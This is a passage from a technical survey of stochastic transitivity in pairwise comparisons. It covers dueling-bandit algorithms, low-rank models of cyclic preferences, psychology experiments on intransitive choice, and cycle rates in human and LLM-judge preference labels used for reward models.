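If every pair's preference probability is at least a fixed margin away from one half, a two-stage method reaches the log²(n)/n rate in polynomial time. It first uses an algorithm by Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel to find the ordering that disagrees with the fewest labels, then fits an SST matrix with that ordering. But the algorithm is too slow for matrices of any reasonable size, and Shah and colleagues left it out of their simulations. They left open whether any polynomial-time method can reach the optimal rate for all SST matrices.

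The simulations compared singular value thresholding with a fitted Thurstone model. The Thurstone fit was more accurate on data from Thurstone or Bradley-Terry models, and its error fell roughly as 1/n. When the better item won every pair with probability 0.9, the Thurstone error stopped falling as n grew, while the thresholding error kept falling. A model with one score per item and a step-shaped link can reproduce those probabilities, so the Thurstone model failed there because of its normal link.

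### Finding a best item with chosen comparisons

A learner can also choose each pair based on earlier results, which is called the dueling bandit problem. Let Δ_ij = p_ij − 1/2 be the lead of item i over item j. In 2011, Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims studied the problem under SST and a second condition, the stochastic triangle inequality, which requires Δ_ik ≤ Δ_ij + Δ_jk whenever i ranks above j and j above k. SST sets a minimum for Δ_ik, and the triangle inequality sets a maximum. Bradley-Terry matrices satisfy both conditions. The triangle inequality fails if A beats B and B beats C only slightly more than half the time, but A always beats C.

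The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) also lists a relaxed form of SST, which requires γΔ_ik to be at least the larger of Δ_ij and Δ_jk for some constant γ ≥ 1. The running example, with p_AB = 0.8 and p_BC = 0.7, meets this condition with γ = 1.2 if p_AC is 0.75, and with γ = 3 if p_AC is 0.6.

Two items may be so evenly matched that no feasible number of comparisons reveals the better one. The usual goal is therefore to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an acceptable item, meaning one that no other item leads by more than ε. A ranking is acceptable if no item leads one placed above it by more than ε. The table shows how the number of comparisons grows with n when ε and δ are fixed. The results come from *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017), *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* (Falahatgar,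 Hao and colleagues, 2017), and *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning* (Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues, 2018).

| Assumption | Acceptable item | Acceptable ranking |
|---|---|---|
| SST and triangle inequality | n | n log n |
| SST | n | at least n² |
| MST | n | at least n² |
| WST | at least n² | at least n² |

Comparing every pair about log n times is enough for an acceptable ranking in all four cases.

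**Knockout search.** When SST and the triangle inequality both hold, a knockout tournament finds an acceptable item. It pairs the items at random, repeats each comparison many times, and sends the winners to the next round. The best item, A, may lose a match, but with enough repetitions it almost certainly loses only to an item X that it leads by at most a small amount ε₁. The best item left is then either X or an item ranked between A and X, and by SST, A's lead over that item is also at most ε₁.

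The same thing can happen in later rounds, with losses of at most ε₂, ε₃ and so on. By the triangle inequality, A's lead over the final winner is at most the sum of these losses. Falahatgar and colleagues shrink the allowed losses by a factor of 2^(1/3) per round, so they add up to no more than ε. Smaller losses require more repetitions of each match, and this number grows by a factor of 2^(2/3) per round, but each round has half as many matches as the one before. The number of comparisons per round therefore falls, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor, and the total is proportional to n.

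Without the triangle inequality, a series of small losses can lead from the best item to a much worse one. Falahatgar and colleagues simulated ten items in which the best item always beat the bottom five and all other pairs were nearly tied. The best item can lose narrowly to item 3, which can then lose narrowly to item 8, even though item 8 would always lose to the best item. The knockout method was allowed to fail 10% of the time, but it failed 12% of the time when the lead in the near-ties was 0.001 and 26% when it was 0.0001.

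Sequential elimination avoids this problem. It keeps one champion and tests the remaining items against it one at a time. A challenger that leads by at least ε replaces the champion, and one that is behind does not. If the challenger's lead is between zero and ε, either outcome is harmless. As long as the tests are right, the champion never gets worse. If the best item fails its test against X, it leads X by less than ε, and by SST its lead over any later, better champion is no larger. In the same simulation with leads of 0.0001, sequential elimination found an acceptable item in every run.

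The number of comparisons sequential elimination needs includes an extra factor of log n, which Falahatgar and colleagues remove by discarding most of the items first. With 100 items, and the better item in each pair winning 60% of the time, sequential elimination used about 57,000 comparisons, or roughly 570 for each of its 99 tests. Testing all 4,950 pairs as thoroughly would take 50 times as many.

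Under MST, the best item can be nearly tied with a champion X and still have a large lead over X′, the item that replaces X, if X′ is also nearly tied with X. A stricter replacement rule prevents this. Suppose we could tell exactly whether a lead exceeds ε, and replaced the champion only when the challenger's lead does. If an item fails against X, its lead over X is at most ε, while any X′ that later replaces X has a lead over X of more than ε. Under MST, the item's lead over X is at least the smaller of its lead over X′ and the lead of X′ over X. Since the lead of X′ over X is more than ε, the item's lead over X′ must be at most ε. Real tests cannot tell exactly whether a lead exceeds ε, so a working method needs more care, but Falahatgar and colleagues prove that a linear number of comparisons is enough.

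**Under WST.** Suppose 128 items have a fixed ranking, and each beats the one directly below it 95% of the time, while all other pairs are so close to even that the better item's lead can't be detected. WST holds because the higher-ranked item is favored in every pair. Every item except the top one loses heavily to the item just above it, so only the top item is acceptable. To win a knockout tournament, the top item has to win seven matches, almost all of them close to even, so its chance is only slightly better than 1 in 128.

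Other searches have the same difficulty. Only 127 of the 8,128 pairs are informative, and the learner can reject an item only by finding the one item directly above it. Rejecting most items therefore requires looking at a number of pairs proportional to n².

Near-ties increase the number of comparisons needed. If every pair had a clear winner, WST would be enough to find the best item in n − 1 matches, because a new champion would also beat everything the old one had beaten. *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (2023) allows annotators to report a tie and gives a method whose worst-case number of comparisons falls from quadratic in n to order n log n if the preferences are transitive. Wu, Xu and colleagues aim for the exact ranking without assuming SST. The number of comparisons their method needs depends only on the probabilities for adjacent items in the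 ranking, so near-ties between distant items, like those in the example, would not increase it.

### Ranking all the items

Under SST alone, a single pair can make ranking require many comparisons. Suppose the first of n items always beats the last and every other pair is almost exactly even. An acceptable ranking only has to put the first item above the last, but a learner that doesn't know which pair matters has to search for it. After n²/20 comparisons, the chance of having tried that pair is about 10%. Otherwise the learner can only guess, so the ranking is right about 55% of the time. The triangle inequality rules out this case, because it limits the first item's lead over the last to the sum of two leads near zero, and here that lead is one half.

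When the triangle inequality holds, Falahatgar and colleagues rank a random sample of items, use a noisy binary search to place each remaining item between two sampled items, and then rank the items within each gap. This takes slightly more than n log n comparisons, which their 2018 paper reduces to n log n.

The quadratic lower bound depends on requiring every pair to be right to within ε. In the example, a learner who misses the special pair gets only one of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs wrong, which hardly affects the mean squared error that Shah and colleagues use. So with few comparisons, SST can be enough to estimate the matrix well on average but not to guarantee a ranking without large mistakes.

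Borda scores can be learned from few comparisons whether or not the matrix is transitive. An item's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, so its win rate against random opponents estimates the score directly. Falahatgar and colleagues show that finding an item with a nearly best Borda score takes a number of comparisons proportional to n, and ranking the items by Borda score takes order n log n. Since a Bradley-Terry fit to equally sampled pairs ranks items by Borda score, its ranking takes few comparisons to learn even when preferences are cyclic.

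### Defining and finding a winner when preferences are cyclic

A cyclic matrix may have no Condorcet winner, so a learner needs another definition of "best". A Copeland winner is an item that beats the most other items. A von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over items such that an item drawn from it beats any given item at least half the time. If a Condorcet winner exists, both definitions select it.

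In the running example with p_AC = 0.4, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three items are Copeland winners with one victory each. The von Neumann winner puts probability 1/3 on A, 1/6 on B and 1/2 on C. Against A, for instance, B's win probability is 0.3 below 1/2 and C's is 0.1 above it, and these differences cancel when weighted by the probabilities of B and C. A has the highest Borda score, 0.6 compared with 0.45 for each of the others, but the von Neumann winner puts the most probability on C.

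*Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) compares definitions of the winner, using matrices of preferences between search-engine ranking methods. The Copeland and von Neumann winners overlapped in 99.94% of the matrices, but the Copeland and Borda winners overlapped in only 51.49%. Under SST the Copeland and Borda winners would coincide, so nearly half of the matrices must violate SST, though they need not contain cycles.

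*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) reports results for more than a million preference matrices sampled from a search dataset. No von Neumann winner mixed more than five items, and fewer than 0.03% mixed five. Preferences between chatbot answers may behave differently, because the items compared here were whole ranking methods.

If the probabilities are unrestricted, finding even an approximate winner by pairwise victories takes on the order of n² comparisons in the worst case, according to earlier results that Falahatgar and colleagues cite.

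Cycles also make it harder to compute a ranking. One natural compromise is the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results. If there are no cycles and no ties, this is the majority ranking, and sorting finds it quickly. With cycles, finding it is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless one also exists for a large class of other problems that researchers believe to be intractable. This difficulty matters for hundreds of items but not for a handful of answers, since a computer can check all 362,880 orderings of nine answers.

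The ranking with the fewest contradictions can also be a poor one. Shah and colleagues give an example with three equal groups of items, X, Y and Z. Items in X and Y are evenly matched, but items in Z lose to those in X every time and to those in Y only 75% of the time. The matrix is SST by the ordering definition, with X first. Placing Y before X produces just as few contradictions on average, because the swap affects only the comparisons between X and Y, and each group wins half of those. The results against Z would show that X belongs first, but this method doesn't use them to order X and Y.

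### A low-rank model that allows cycles

*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) replaces transitivity with the assumption that a few factors explain most of M, the matrix of log-odds. M is skew-symmetric (m_ij = −m_ji).

In the simplest version, each item has two coordinates, a and b, and the log-odds that i beats j are

m_ij = a_i b_j − b_i a_j.

If b equals 1 for every item, this is a_i − a_j, the Bradley-Terry model. Cycles are possible when b varies. For example, three items spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.70. Each further pair of coordinates adds a term of the same form and raises the rank of M by two. Some general preference models for language model responses use this construction.

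Lee and Chen cap the nuclear norm of M, the sum of its singular values, at C·n instead of fixing the number of coordinates. This allows many weak factors alongside a few strong ones. They choose the M within this limit that makes the observed results most probable. The problem is convex, so an algorithm can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one.

If the chance that a pair meets is of order q, the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities is at most of order C/√(qn). Lee and Chen prove a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on this rate for the class as a whole. For a fixed C, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of e is proportional to n/e², compared with roughly n/e for the optimal method under SST. Cyclic preferences can therefore also be learned from a number of comparisons proportional to n, although high accuracy takes more comparisons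 than under SST. Both assumptions help by linking the probabilities of different pairs, which MST and WST do only loosely.

In simulations with 500 to 2,000 items, the low-rank model had a smaller error than Bradley-Terry in every setting. Its error fell as the number of items grew, while the Bradley-Terry error hardly changed. The test favored the low-rank model because Lee and Chen generated the data from low-rank matrices and gave their method the correct limit on the nuclear norm.

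They also tested both models on professional matches in men's tennis and StarCraft II, a strategy video game. They held out 30% of the matches for testing and used part of the rest to choose C.

| | StarCraft II, 2010–2016 | Men's tennis, 2000–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the training set | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs of players who met in the training set | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Winners predicted by the low-rank model | 76.6% | 65.2% |
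| Winners predicted by Bradley-Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |

The low-rank model was 5.3 percentage points better on StarCraft II and 0.6 points worse on tennis. Lee and Chen suggest that StarCraft players can choose among units and strategies that counter one another, while top tennis players need to be good at everything because opponents quickly exploit a weakness. They expect more intransitivity at lower levels of tennis but did not test this. (Their log-likelihoods favor the same model in each case. But the published totals are at least twice as bad as coin-toss predictions would give on test sets of the size described, so the accuracies are probably the safer comparison.)

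The better predictions for StarCraft could have causes other than majority cycles. Bradley-Terry can rank players wrongly when SST fails or when some pairs meet much more often than others, so a better ranking might close part of the gap. The models also don't account for match dates. If a player improves over several years, the results against early and late opponents can look inconsistent even if there was a clear ranking at every moment. Because Lee and Chen split individual matches between training and testing, the low-rank model may also have benefited from training on other matches between the same two players. Comparing the low-rank model with the best single ranking, and with a Bradley-Terry model whose scores change over time, would help separate these explanations.

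Lee and Chen also report that 70% of the 1.25 billion triples of StarCraft players violate stochastic transitivity in the fitted model. They count a triple if some player does at least as well against the stronger of the other two as against the weaker. Such a triple violates SST but need not be a cycle. With uniformly random probabilities, 75% of triples would violate SST and only 25% would be cyclic. The 70% is also calculated from estimated probabilities, most of them for pairs who never played each other, so it does not show how often StarCraft players beat one another in a circle.

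## Experiments on people's repeated choices

Psychologists estimate one person's preference matrix by having that person choose between the same pairs many times. With 20 repetitions of a pair, the observed share of choices for either option is typically off by about ten percentage points, so these experiments can reveal large violations of transitivity but not small ones. They show that people break strong stochastic transitivity (SST) in a predictable way when some pairs are easier to compare than others. Majority cycles within one person are harder to establish. The best-known examples date from 1969, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret them.

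### Asking each question once

In 1954, Kenneth May published an experiment in which 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Someone who always picks the partner who is better in two of the three respects will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Seventeen students showed this cycle, and none showed the reverse one.

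The whole group preferred X to Y by 39 to 23, Y to Z by 57 to 5, and Z to X by 33 to 29. These totals form a majority cycle, but the last margin is small enough to be due to chance. The 17 circular sets of answers don't show that any student's choice probabilities were cyclic, because one answer per pair can form a circle by chance. A student who chose X over Y 63% of the time, Y over Z 92% and Z over X 49% would have no cycle in their probabilities but would still give all three of these answers 28% of the time, about the share May observed.

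Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, lists seven preference experiments from 1953 to 1962, including May's and Davidson and Marschak's, and says that none found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity (WST). He thought most of them used too many options and too few repetitions.

### Why similar options break strong transitivity

Suppose a person compares two gambles by glancing nine times at either the payoff or the chance of winning, chosen at random each time. The person adds up the differences in score and picks whichever gamble is ahead. Gamble A scores 7 for payoff and 2 for chance, B scores 6 and 2, and C scores 2 and 5.

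A and B differ only in payoff, so A beats B unless all nine glances fall on the chance of winning, which gives A a win rate of 99.8%. Against C, A gains 5 points from each glance at the payoff and loses 3 from each glance at the chance of winning. It therefore needs at least four glances at the payoff to win, which happens 74.6% of the time. B gains 4 and loses 3 against C, so it also needs at least four and beats C just as often.

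On average, A scores half a point more than B and a full point more than C, yet it beats B far more often than it beats C. Under SST, A would have to beat C at least 99.8% of the time. The choice probability depends on the pair as well as on the two scores, because a small advantage decides almost every choice when the other option is not better in any respect. Moderate utility models capture this effect by dividing the score gap by a distance between the two options.

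The example is a simplified version of decision field theory, in which a person's attention moves between attributes and the differences between the options add up until one is far enough ahead to be chosen. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and González-Vallejo (2009) call it one of very few models that can explain violations of stochastic transitivity. In the theory's usual form, the accumulated differences are normally distributed, so the strong form of stochastic transitivity can fail but the weak form holds, as in Thurstone's general model.

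Experiments have found this pattern in both perceptual judgments and choices between gambles. In the 1969 paper that proved the theorem on simple scalability, Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo also asked people which of two geometric figures was larger. People detected small differences in size more easily when the figures had similar shapes, which violated SST. In *Similarity and Choice* (1994), Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini reported similar violations in choices between gambles. They proposed that when two gambles are alike in one attribute, people give more weight to the difference in the other. WST largely held in these studies, so the options could still be ranked.

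*Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews several decades of such research. It ranks the consistency principles that economists use to define rationality, from perfect consistency (the most demanding) to WST (the least). According to the review, people violate these principles under identifiable conditions, and many of the violations have related causes. Fewer studies have examined moderate stochastic transitivity (MST), as He and Natenzon point out, so a rejection of SST often leaves open whether MST would have held.

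### Gambles built to produce cycles

Tversky designed five gambles in which each step down in payoff brought a slightly better chance of winning.

| Gamble | Payoff | Chance of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | 7/24 | $1.46 |
| B | $4.75 | 8/24 | $1.58 |
| C | $4.50 | 9/24 | $1.69 |
| D | $4.25 | 10/24 | $1.77 |
| E | $4.00 | 11/24 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble's payoff as a number, but its chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chance between neighboring gambles and choose the one with the higher payoff. He expected these participants to choose E over A, however, because the difference in chance between those two was too large to ignore. These choices would form a cycle, and they follow the same kind of threshold rule as the car buyer's.

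He first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, who chose three times between each pair of neighbors and between A and E. To qualify, a student had to prefer the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighboring pairs, and to prefer E to A. Eight students qualified, whereas about three would have if all 18 had chosen at random.

The eight students then made each of the ten comparisons 20 times over five weekly sessions. Tversky mixed in choices between five other gambles so the students would not remember their earlier answers. He also told them they would play one of their chosen gambles for money.

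Participant 1 chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80%, D over E 85%, and E over A 85%. On average, the student chose the gamble with the higher payoff 81% of the time when the two were one step apart in the order A to E, 65% at two steps, 43% at three and 15% at four. If each gamble had a single score that fell from A to E, these percentages would rise with distance instead.

For six of the eight students, the observed majority choices violated WST, always in the direction Tversky predicted. The violations were significant by his test for five students. One student explained in an interview that he took the higher payoff when the chances of winning were close and the better chance when they were far apart. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so, but wasn't sure.

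The results for these eight students are valid despite the screening, because the choices in the main experiment were new. But they are little evidence of how common such cycles are, because the students were selected for showing the pattern. The pattern also depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students the screening questions for three sets of gambles. With the original set, 13 met the criterion. Only six did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and eight when he shrank the steps in payoff. Choosing by coin toss would have produced between five and six on average.

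In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants who differed in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky selected 15 students who seemed to ignore small differences in ability, and constructed sets of five applicants around their estimated thresholds. Each student made each comparison three times. Based on each student's majority choices, 30.7% of the triples violated weak stochastic transitivity (WST). The expected rate was 19.9% if WST held and 30.2% if the students followed the threshold rule. Three repetitions are too few to establish a cycle for any one student, and the triples are not independent because they share pairs.

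People's preferences can be cyclic even when they consider every attribute. Tversky's additive difference model applies a function to the difference in each attribute and adds up the results. He proved that with three or more attributes, the model avoids cycles among all possible options only if every function is linear. The sum is then the difference between the two options' scores, and SST also holds. With two attributes, the functions may be curved, but they must be the same apart from a change of units. A small set of options can be free of cycles even when the functions don't meet these conditions.

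### Testing against every ranking

To test WST, one compares the observed choices with the closest matrix that satisfies it. For any given ranking, the closest matrix keeps the observed share of each pair that agrees with the ranking and moves every other pair to one half. If a pair has n repetitions and an observed share p, moving it to one half adds

2n[p log 2p + (1 − p) log 2(1 − p)]

to the test statistic. Five gambles have 120 possible rankings, and the right statistic is the smallest total over all of them.

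Tversky's statistic for participant 4 was 15.94, the largest of the eight. That is the value for the ranking E, D, C, B, A, which contradicts three of the participant's majorities: 65% for B over C, 70% for C over D and 85% for D over E. The ranking C, D, E, B, A contradicts only two, 65% for B over C and 60% for E over C, and its value is only 2.6. So the participant's choices were much closer to transitive than one would conclude from the published statistic.

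The usual chi-square tables also give the wrong significance levels, because WST is a set of inequalities. Suppose the only inequality is p ≥ 1/2 and the true probability is exactly 1/2. About half of all samples satisfy the inequality, so their test statistic is zero, and the rest follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The 5% cutoff is therefore 2.71 instead of the usual 3.84. When several inequalities meet, the statistic follows a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions, which an order-constrained test uses in place of the usual tables. The weights depend on the shape of the allowed region near the best-fitting point.

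Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalyzed Tversky's data with the correct distribution in 1985 and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper in the preceding 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the reanalysis. A 2005 Bayesian comparison by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson again supported Tversky, though only among the models they considered.

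### Rankings that change between choices

Regenwetter and colleagues raise the more basic objection that Condorcet's paradox can occur within one person. In their example, a professor always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in three classrooms, and over many weeks her choices form a cycle in which she picks each place over the next two-thirds of the time.

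They therefore test whether some mixture of rankings could have produced the data. As with a population of rankings, this requires p_AB + p_BC + p_CA to lie between 1 and 2 for every triple. With up to five options, any data that meet this condition fit some mixture. Data can satisfy WST and violate these triangle inequalities, or the reverse. A second professor in their example chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C 70% of the time. The majority choices follow the ranking A, B, C, so WST holds, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so no mixture of rankings fits.

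Their results for Tversky's eight students are below. The p-value is the chance of a misfit at least this large if a mixture of rankings is correct.

| Participant | Tversky's statistic against WST | Triangle inequalities violated, out of 20 | p-value for a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.82 | 6 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 7.84 | 2 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 6.02 | 7 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 15.94 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5.18 | 1 | 0.20 |
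| 6 | 7.36 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0 | fits exactly |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0 | fits exactly |

Only participant 3 is significant at the 5% level, although participant 6 misses it very narrowly.

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, without screening them. The students made every comparison 20 times for three sets of five gambles: Tversky's gambles with updated payoffs, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as movie rentals. Two of the 54 resulting data sets, both from the same student, violated the inequalities significantly. Chance alone would produce two or three at the 5% level. According to the published table, 36 of the 54 satisfied every inequality exactly, although the paper's text gives 23.

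In a check of its power, the test rejected 76.6% of 1,000 simulated data sets. Each had 20 choices per pair, drawn from a random matrix of choice probabilities that no mixture of rankings could produce. But random matrices can be far from any mixture, and the test is less likely to detect small departures. Participant 1's observed shares violate six inequalities, so no mixture of rankings could have them as its true probabilities. With 20 repetitions, the p-value is 0.34. With 100 repetitions in the same proportions, it would be about 0.02.

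They also reanalyzed 107 data sets in which many people each answered once. Twelve were outside the allowed region, and four of those violations were statistically significant. These results are weak evidence about individuals, because ordinary disagreement between people is also a mixture of rankings.

### Why counting cyclic triples misleads

Many studies measure intransitivity by counting cyclic triples. When a single choice breaks an otherwise consistent ranking, this count depends heavily on which pair the choice involves. Suppose someone prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If they prefer 0 to 2, there is one cyclic triple. If they prefer 0 to 101 instead, there are 100, because each number in between completes a cycle.

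When people choose repeatedly, a count of cyclic triples doesn't separate indecision from cyclic preferences, because near-even choices often produce cycles by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues counted the cyclic triples in each of a student's 20 rounds of choices and added them up. A student who tossed coins would average 50 cyclic triples out of 200. The two data sets that failed their test of transitivity had 29 and 46. Twelve that passed had more than 29, including six that satisfied all of the test's inequalities exactly.

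Counting violated inequalities has the same problem. Participant 1 violated six and participant 5 only one, but participant 5 had the lower p-value. Six small violations can be weaker evidence than one larger violation, so a test has to measure how far the choices are from the allowed region.

### Replies to the mixture test

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) objects that choice proportions alone cannot show which preferences a person holds from one moment to the next. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and has the opposite preferences on the other half. Every proportion is then one half, which fits a mixture of rankings perfectly, although this person's preferences never form a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but prefer the simpler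 explanation.

Birnbaum also disputes the assumption that a person draws a new ranking independently for every choice. If preferences last for a whole session, the answers within it are related, and choice proportions leave out that information. His alternative is to ask each question twice in a session, which helps separate lasting preferences from random errors. If the error rate is 10% on every pair, the two answers will disagree 18% of the time. Someone whose ranking is A, B, C will give the circular answers "A over B, B over C, C over A" 8.1% of the time, but will give them both times only 0.7% of the time. Someone who really has these circular preferences will give them both times 53% of the time.

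This method has also produced little evidence of cycles. *Risky decision making* (2016) says that recent attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment did not reproduce his pattern, and it finds very few participants, if any, whose preferences are truly intransitive. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) had earlier reported no consensus on whether any situation produces systematic violations of transitivity.

Other researchers interpret the replications differently. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor describe fitting a simplified version of Tversky's additive difference model to individual choices from six replications. The model fits most participants well, and many of the data sets violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicts. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024) refitted Tversky's data and four replications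 and found strong evidence against transitive models for some participants.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as intransitive. A person whose ranking changes from day to day can have a cyclic preference matrix without ever having circular preferences, so both sides can be right about the same data. Singh and Davidov attribute much of the controversy to faulty statistics and the lack of a suitable framework. No scalar reward model can reproduce the majorities in a cyclic matrix, whatever caused the cycle, so the results on weak stochastic transitivity (WST) are more relevant here than the mixture results. The WST results are consistent with cyclic matrices in a minority of people who choose between specially designed gambles.

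Response times offer another way to separate cycles from noise. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Michele Garagnani used them in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2022). They assume that the strength of a person's preference between X and Y varies from moment to moment, and that stronger preferences lead to faster choices. If the person chooses X at least as often as Y within every time limit, then preferences for X above any given strength must be at least as frequent as preferences for Y above that strength, so the average preference cannot favor Y.

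If each option has its own utility at every moment, the average utility differences around a loop of options add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. A cycle in the average preferences therefore rules out every random utility model, including those in which a person's ranking changes. Among the cycles for which the method could determine all the preferences, 19% in one dataset and 14% in another were cycles in the average preferences, and the rest could be noise. This conclusion assumes that the speed of a choice reflects only the strength of preference. It would be less secure if people chose one option faster for another reason, such as familiarity.

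*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) cites this work as evidence of cyclic preferences in human data. The work supports the claim that individuals can have such preferences. But the percentages are shares of the cycles that occurred, so they do not show how common cycles are. They also come from laboratory choices rather than comparisons of chatbot answers.

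### Where strong transitivity survives

Shah and colleagues justify their use of SST partly by citing a 1997 experiment by Parker Ballinger and Nathaniel Wilcox, who concluded that "SST usually survives scrutiny". That experiment differs from the similarity experiments in its stimuli and in what it tests, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

Ballinger and Wilcox used choices between lotteries to compare several explanations of why people choose inconsistently. They rejected every specific probability distribution they tried, but usually could not reject SST, which makes no assumption about the shape of the link function. The similarity experiments tested for violations by combining an easy comparison with harder ones. SST can hold for one set of options and fail for another, and it is most likely to hold when all the pairs are about equally hard to compare.

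Failing to reject SST is also weak evidence for it if any violation would be small. In the running example with p_AC = 0.75, SST fails by only five percentage points. With 20 repetitions of each pair, the difference between the two observed shares has a standard error of 13 percentage points, more than twice the size of the violation. Detecting the violation with 80% power would take about 860 repetitions of each pair. In the example with nine glances, the shares are 99.8% and 74.6%, so 20 repetitions would usually be enough to detect the violation.

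Shah and colleagues also cite Tversky's 1972 work on elimination by aspects as support for SST. In that theory, a person picks an attribute at random, favoring more important ones, and discards any option that lacks it. Attributes that both options share have no effect, so the theory can explain the child's choices between the two bicycles and the pony. The theory implies MST but allows violations of SST, so it supports the similarity explanation rather than SST.

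### From gambles to long texts

Annotators who compare chatbot answers probably show the same similarity effect. If two answers are identical except that one contains an arithmetic mistake, nearly everyone who notices the mistake will choose the other answer. Either answer might still be hard to compare with a third that takes a different approach. Preferences would then violate SST without forming a cycle. How often this happens depends on how many near-copies the comparisons include, which experiments with gambles cannot measure.

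The laboratory method would be difficult to repeat with texts. Tversky's participants could forget which of several similar gambles they had chosen, but a reader is likely to remember a long answer, so a second judgment would not be independent of the first. Experimenters also know exactly how their gambles differ, whereas two answers can differ in many ways that nobody has listed. Five answers form ten pairs, so 20 repetitions would require 200 comparisons from every annotator for a single prompt. Annotation projects instead pool a few labels from different people, so a cycle in the pooled matrix need not reflect any one annotator's preferences.

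## Measurements on annotators and language models

Reward models learn from labels that people or language models give to pairs of answers. Language model judges produce circular labels much less often than random choice would, and a judge with one fixed ranking and a modest rate of random errors could produce them as often as these judges do. Repeated sampling suggests that several language models violate strong stochastic transitivity (SST), some by wide margins. It is less clear how many majority cycles their preferences contain. The question also remains open for annotators, because the human datasets discussed here rarely include both many labels per pair and pairs that form a loop.

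### What human labels can show

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled the largest of these datasets from existing sources. It has 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions, an average of more than four comparisons per question. Judging by the sizes of the sources, about 95% or more of these preferences come from a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments. In that collection, one comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later and still has a higher score. Each comment has a single score, so these labels can't form a cycle even if the readers' preferences did.

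The dataset also draws on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two chatbots' answers to their own question and vote for the better one. A preference cycle needs at least three answers to the same question, so these votes cannot show one because each question has only two.

MT-Bench comes closer to what is needed, with six answers to each of 160 prompts and several human labels for many of the pairs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that the labels were unanimous for 1,132 of 1,814 pairs. But unanimity among two or three people is weak evidence of a lopsided preference. If people choose one answer with probability 0.7, two labels agree 58% of the time and all three agree 37%.

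One dataset that Chawla and colleagues use has five labels per pair but very few loops, meaning triples in which people compared all three pairs. It contains 4,030 jokes, and each joke appears in 14 pairs. If the organizers chose the pairs at random, we would expect only about 370 loops among the 11 billion possible triples. The 50 jokes that Chawla and colleagues drew from this set would then include about four compared pairs, far too few for a human preference matrix.

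Establishing a majority cycle takes many more than one to five labels per pair. Suppose a population has Condorcet's cycle, in which each answer beats the next with probability 2/3. To have an 80% chance of finding all three majorities significant at the 5% level, we would need about 80 independent labels for each pair. If the probability were 0.6, we would need about 240. With only one to five, a cycle could easily appear by chance, and finding none would not show that the preferences are transitive.

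### Circular labels from language model judges

Jahan and colleagues tested three language models as judges of long answers. They asked for each judgment three times, using the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable, and took the majority. GPT-4o's judgments were circular in 4.7% of triples, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%.

Jahan and colleagues left out triples that they considered untestable, which raises the rate of cycles expected from coin tosses above the usual 25%. In their illustration, the judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A. If B wins both of its comparisons, the third cannot complete a cycle, so they exclude the triple. Coin tosses would then produce cycles in 33% of the remaining triples, or 50% if they also excluded triples in which B loses both.

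All three judges produce cycles at well below these rates, but random errors could still explain the cycles. If each judge had a fixed ranking and reversed each pair independently with the same probability, Gemini-2.5 would have to reverse 6% to 12% of pairs to produce its cycle rate, and GPT-4o would have to reverse 2% to 3%.

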